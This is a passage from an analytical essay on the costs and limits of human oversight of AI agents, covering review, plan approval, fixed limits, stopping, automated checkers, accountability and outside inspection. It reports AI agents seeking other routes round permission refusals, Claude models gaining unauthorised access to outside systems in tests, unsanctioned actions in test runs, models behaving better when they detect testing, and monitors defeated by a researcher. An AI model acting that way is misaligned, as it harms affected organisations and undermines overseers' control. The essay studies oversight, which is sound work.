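| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements that people should decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |
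| Gain over the AI alone, in percentage points | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Human decisions per error avoided | about 20 | about 35 |

The figures for selective review are predicted from the earlier participants' performance, not measured in a new experiment. People would decide less than a third as many statements as before, but avoiding one error would take almost twice as many human decisions. If each decision cost $10, avoiding an error would cost about $350 instead of $200. Selective review would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points over no review, so competition would probably end it wherever errors cost firms little.

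A firm should also review fewer cases as its AI improves. In the first example, reviewing the 2,000 uncertain cases would add errors once the AI erred in fewer than about 5.7 percent of them. To keep its results accurate, the firm should stop reviewing once its reviewers no longer improve even the AI's least certain answers.

A small share of hard cases can require human work for a long time, as at the US Postal Service. In the 1990s its machines could read fewer than half of addresses, and people at 55 centres looked at images of the rest and typed them in. The centres once employed about 32,000 people, according to NALC, the letter carriers' union. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports that the centres processed 19 billion images in 1997. Machines can now read about 99 percent of addresses, and only the Salt Lake City centre remains. It opened in 1994 and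 was expected to operate for only ten years, but it still had more than 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS (2024).

The daily number of images is about 4 percent of the 1997 average, partly because people write fewer letters by hand. When a machine can't read an address, the Postal Service still has to pay a person to read it or leave the letter undelivered. A diagnostic AI, however, produces a diagnosis even when its confidence is low, and a hospital can accept that diagnosis without paying anyone to review it.

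Review based on stakes can last longer, although the stakes needed to justify it rise as AI improves. If the AI in the earlier example errs in 0.05 percent of its confident cases instead of 0.5 percent, reviewing one of them pays only if an error would cost more than about $52,000, up from $5,200. A bank would stop checking many medium-sized transfers but might still check those that could bankrupt it. These reviews are worth paying for only if reviewers still notice errors when errors are very rare.

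Audit samples are affordable for organisations that make many decisions. Showing that an error rate is below 0.01 percent requires reviewing about 30,000 cases and finding no errors. At $10 per case, that costs $300,000, or 3 cents per decision for an organisation that makes ten million decisions. A small clinic could not afford such a sample, but several clinics that use the same AI in the same way could share one.

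It may be harder to find auditors who know the right answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky examined 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently judged wrongly and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Once an AI is more accurate than its auditors, many of the errors they report will be the auditors' own mistakes. Auditors can reduce this problem by using better evidence than the AI had when it decided. A hospital can compare an AI's readings with later biopsies or patient outcomes, and SNAP auditors interview households again. This evidence is slow and expensive to collect, but an audit needs it for only a few thousand cases.

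## Moving human control from single decisions to plans, limits and responsibility

If reviewers no longer improve even the AI's least certain answers, an organisation can stop reviewing those answers and still control the system. Its staff can approve the AI's plans, limit what it may do, stop it, choose the automated checks it has to pass, or take responsibility for the results. These methods all need far fewer human decisions than reviewing answers does, but each lets through some errors that a good reviewer would catch.

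### Approving plans and goals

An agent can show its user a plan before it starts work. If a task takes 200 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, approving them all takes about 33 minutes, while reading the plan might take five. The time saved grows as AI improves, because a better agent can do more work under one plan.

Plan approval is good at catching a misunderstood goal before it spoils every later step. Users seem to take it seriously, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single actions.

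But no plan covers every choice the agent will make. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. Users can edit its plan before it starts and take over the browser at any point. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets.

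That task is easy to plan, yet 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two users noticed.

An agent that asked about every such choice would interrupt its users constantly. Some users also changed their goals once they saw partial results, so even a very detailed plan would have missed some of what they later wanted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite work by Gaole He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

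Plans probably become less informative as agents improve. A manager might approve the goal "run the spring advertising campaign", and the agent might then take thousands of actions, any of which could break the law.

### Judging the finished work

People who approve only the plan need some way to judge the result. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary:

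| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | The answer, with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website and compared the right prices even if the agent misread one of the prices.

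For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the matching part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
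| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display. They also made two more correct judgments, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from right answers that they no longer rejected. With the new display, people who missed an error were also more confident that there was none.

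The new display put a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong. These ticks may have made people too confident. The study had only 12 participants, too few to rule out a gain in accuracy, and even the gain in speed is uncertain. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday use.

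### Fixed limits and consent for irreversible acts

A fixed limit applies even when nobody notices an error. For example, a bank's payment software might refuse any transfer above $1,000 that an AI agent requests unless a person approves it. People set the limit once and reconsider it when the agent's work changes.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon, argues that developers should confine each agent to a "box", meaning exact rules, enforced outside the agent, about which tools it can use and how. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, takes the same position. Developers can tell a language model to respect a limit, but the model cannot reliably enforce that limit on itself.

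A fixed limit is simple, which makes it reliable but crude. The bank's software will stop every $1,001 transfer but can't tell whether a $900 transfer is going to the right supplier. An agent may also respond badly to a refusal. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described this problem to The Register in June 2026. An agent told to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. If it is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. Amazon got much better results by also explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service.

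Limits cost more as AI improves, because they block more actions that the AI would have carried out well. Suppose a limit blocks actions worth $5 each, any of which might do $10 million of damage. Lifting the limit pays only if fewer than one in two million of these actions would do that damage. By the 3/n rule, a firm would need six million such actions without a disaster to show that its AI is this safe. A firm that waits for this evidence will keep the limit long after the AI seems reliable, and much longer than a firm that considers only the value of the blocked actions.

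A firm can require human consent for some actions instead of forbidding them. AWS wants a person to make the final decision when an agent could change valuable live data, move money or send sensitive information outside the company. If an agent takes a million actions a year and one in a thousand is irreversible, people have to approve about four per working day instead of 4,000, so they have time to read each request properly. But nearly all the requests will still be harmless, so people may overlook the rare bad one. Some users of Magentic-UI, which requests approval before doing anything irreversible, also wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or refusing.

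AWS recommends giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. A firm would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and the outcome. If the record is good, people could check one type of operation afterwards instead of beforehand, and later stop checking it. This works for common errors. But AWS itself warns about people habitually approving requests without reading them, and 10,000 approvals made that way are weak evidence. Good outcomes in 10,000 operations are also weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that happens once in a million.

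AWS accepts that some limits should probably stay for the foreseeable future, because crossing them would have unacceptable consequences. It also expects that specialised AI agents may eventually replace some fixed limits. These agents could make fewer crude refusals, but they could also make mistakes that a fixed limit can't.

### Monitoring, stopping and undoing

A person who monitors an AI decides only whether to let it continue. One person can watch many agents this way, but a stop may come too late. If an agent wrongly deletes 50 records a second and the person takes 30 seconds to react, the company loses 1,500 records and can restore them only if it has a good backup.

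Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that examines an AI's work afterwards from measures that block an action, and considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. Monitoring afterwards can be enough if someone can still reverse the harm when they find it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Someone watching 50 agents on a screen may have a button that stops them all but no idea which one is making a mistake.

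In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded participants' preferences, so they don't show which method finds the most errors.

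Stopping an AI gets more expensive as the AI does more work. Suppose an alarm might mean an agent is about to cause $1 million of damage. If a pause costs $10,000, the company should stop the agent whenever the chance of damage is above 1 percent. If the agent does ten times as much work and a pause costs $100,000, the company should wait until the chance is above 10 percent, unless the possible damage has grown too. A manager who pays for the pause but not for the damage will wait even longer.

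In November 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, 2026, *Get the foundation right*). He called instead for stricter controls, limits on access and continuous monitoring of agents (Skai.gr, 2026, *AWS*). AWS sells tools for all of these, but his argument is sound for harm that happens faster than people can react. It is weaker for slow harm, such as an agent gradually filling a database with wrong addresses, because a person has time to notice and stop it.

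### Automated checkers

An automated checker can examine every action and stop a bad one before it takes effect, and it does not tire as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. People decide what it should check for, how readily it should flag an action and whether it works well enough to use. They need to make these decisions only when they install the checker and when the AI, the checker or the work changes.

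However, a checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks, especially if both are versions of the same model. Adding more checkers then helps much less than it seems to. Let s be the share of the AI's errors that every checker misses, m the share of the other errors that a single checker misses, and k the number of checkers. If the checkers' remaining mistakes are independent, together they miss

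s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

of the AI's errors. The table shows what happens if each checker misses 10 percent of the errors outside the shared blind spot.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed, no shared blind spot | Errors missed if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

A third checker removes nine-tenths of the errors that two checkers miss if the checkers have no shared blind spot, but almost none if they have one. An organisation can't easily measure s, because none of the checkers flags the errors they all miss. It can reduce s by using checkers that work differently, such as a model from another developer, a fixed rule or a comparison with what happened afterwards. Models from different developers may still make some of the same mistakes if they were trained on similar material.

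A checker can also stop working without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and revised its assessment of that risk for the worse. Such a gap can last even if nobody is tired or careless, because people may take the absence of alarms to mean there was nothing to find.

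Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an unusually detailed example of how automated checks can fail and how people can improve them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where its Claude models had reached the real internet. It found three incidents where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

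The AI agent that carried out the search had missed a set of records. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to 481 million records. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At a minute per record, people would have needed about 85 working years to review them.

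The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, so the search may have missed problems that Claude doesn't recognise.

People therefore still have to judge the checker, using cases where they know the right answer, but this takes far less work than judging every action. A firm might test its checker on a few thousand planted errors each time it changes the AI, while the checker examines millions of real actions. But the firm can plant only errors its staff can think of and recognise. A capable AI may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and the *Risk Report* lists this among the things Anthropic may have underestimated.

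### Amazon's case for responsibility from end to end

Someone also has to be responsible for the choice of checker, limits and goals. In his interview with The Register, Brandwine argued that this responsibility matters more than having a person approve each action. He said that when people approve an agent's actions repeatedly, "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, until they miss a real emergency.

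Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which a named person is responsible for an agent throughout its work. According to The Next Web, every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the company can tell from its records whether a person did something or an agent did it on their behalf. If the agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, the person who deployed it is still responsible. Amazon wants this to make people think carefully before they deploy an agent. Brandwine also points out that agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their jobs or going to jail.

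The nurses are a good example of approval fatigue, which experiments also support. But the case for responsibility needs evidence that people set up an agent more safely when they answer for it, and Brandwine offers none. Besides responsibility, Amazon relies on several layers of limits, and AWS still wants a person to approve the most consequential actions. Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon therefore argues against human approval of every action, but its position leaves room for human review of the few that matter most.

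Holding someone responsible after an outage doesn't restore the lost data. Responsibility prevents harm only if people expect to be held to account and can reduce the danger beforehand. Even then, an employee may have too little at stake. Suppose an extra hour of testing costs $100 and reduces the chance of a $100 million outage by one in 100,000. The hour is worth $1,000 to the company, but only $2 to an engineer who would lose a job worth $200,000. The company therefore has to pay for the hour and give the engineer time for it.

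Without that support, naming a responsible person may only give the company someone to blame. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud services, accused Amazon of defending the reputation of its AI tools more energetically than that of its engineers. That is one critic's opinion, but a company that sells AI tools does have an incentive to want customers to blame an outage on an employee's mistake rather than on the tool.

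### Incident reports and outside inspection

Companies can hold people responsible only for harm that somebody discovers. Incident reports help, partly because they let other organisations learn from one failure. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its normal practice but no longer is.

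A company that reports its own incidents also gets to explain them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists, among other criticisms, that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence that its models had the wrong goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

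Outside inspectors have less reason to prefer a flattering explanation, but they depend on what the company shows them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

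That conclusion gives little reassurance about the safeguards. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. The review was also fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Even so, examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

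Testing a safeguard can reveal more than reading about it. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and defeated existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought doing the same would be very hard for the AI models of the time.

METR's access has varied between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw an unredacted draft and other material. In a review of a February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on its own tests and said that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

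In the autumn of 2026, METR got extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers can't check most of the evidence behind such judgments, because publishing it would also reveal it to Anthropic's rivals.

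More access would not solve the whole problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. She also notes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. An inspector can count wrong decisions in an audit sample, but mostly has to rely on judgment to assess this kind of risk.

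### Whether these controls would survive competition

Competition puts pressure on these controls for the same reason that it puts pressure on reviewers, since most of them cost time or block profitable work. It probably affects them in different ways:

| Form of control | When people decide | Main weakness | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before each task | Misses mistakes in carrying out the plan | Each plan covers more work in less detail |
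| Fixed limits | When they set or change a limit | Can't judge whether a permitted action is sensible | Firms loosen limits that block profitable work |
| Consent for irreversible acts | Before each such act | People may overlook a rare bad request | Firms shorten the list of acts that need consent |
| Stopping and undoing | When something looks wrong | Too late for irreversible harm | Firms tolerate more risk before they pause |
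| Automated checkers | When they install or test a checker | May share the AI's blind spots | Firms keep the checker but test it less |
| Responsibility and inspection | After harm or during an inspection | Can't undo harm | Firms reveal less to outsiders |

Firms are most likely to keep automated checkers, because these let them remove slower human checks. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, a checker that needs one second for each adds about 17 minutes to the task, while a person who needs ten seconds for each adds almost three hours. But even the automated checker may come to seem slow as agents get faster. Its 17 minutes add 3 percent to a task that takes the agent ten hours, but 28 percent if a faster agent finishes the same task in one hour.

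Fixed limits should last where a mistake would hurt the company itself. A company has good reason to stop an agent from deleting its own customer database, even if none of its rivals has such a limit. It has less reason to keep a limit that mainly protects other people, unless a court or regulator makes it pay for their losses.

Pauses are the hardest control for a firm to keep by itself, because all of its work stops while its rivals continue. Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026, according to Cotra. But Anthropic had also dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what its rivals did. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that keeps this flexibility can still pause when it sees a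 danger, but it will have to decide whether to do so when a pause would hurt it most.
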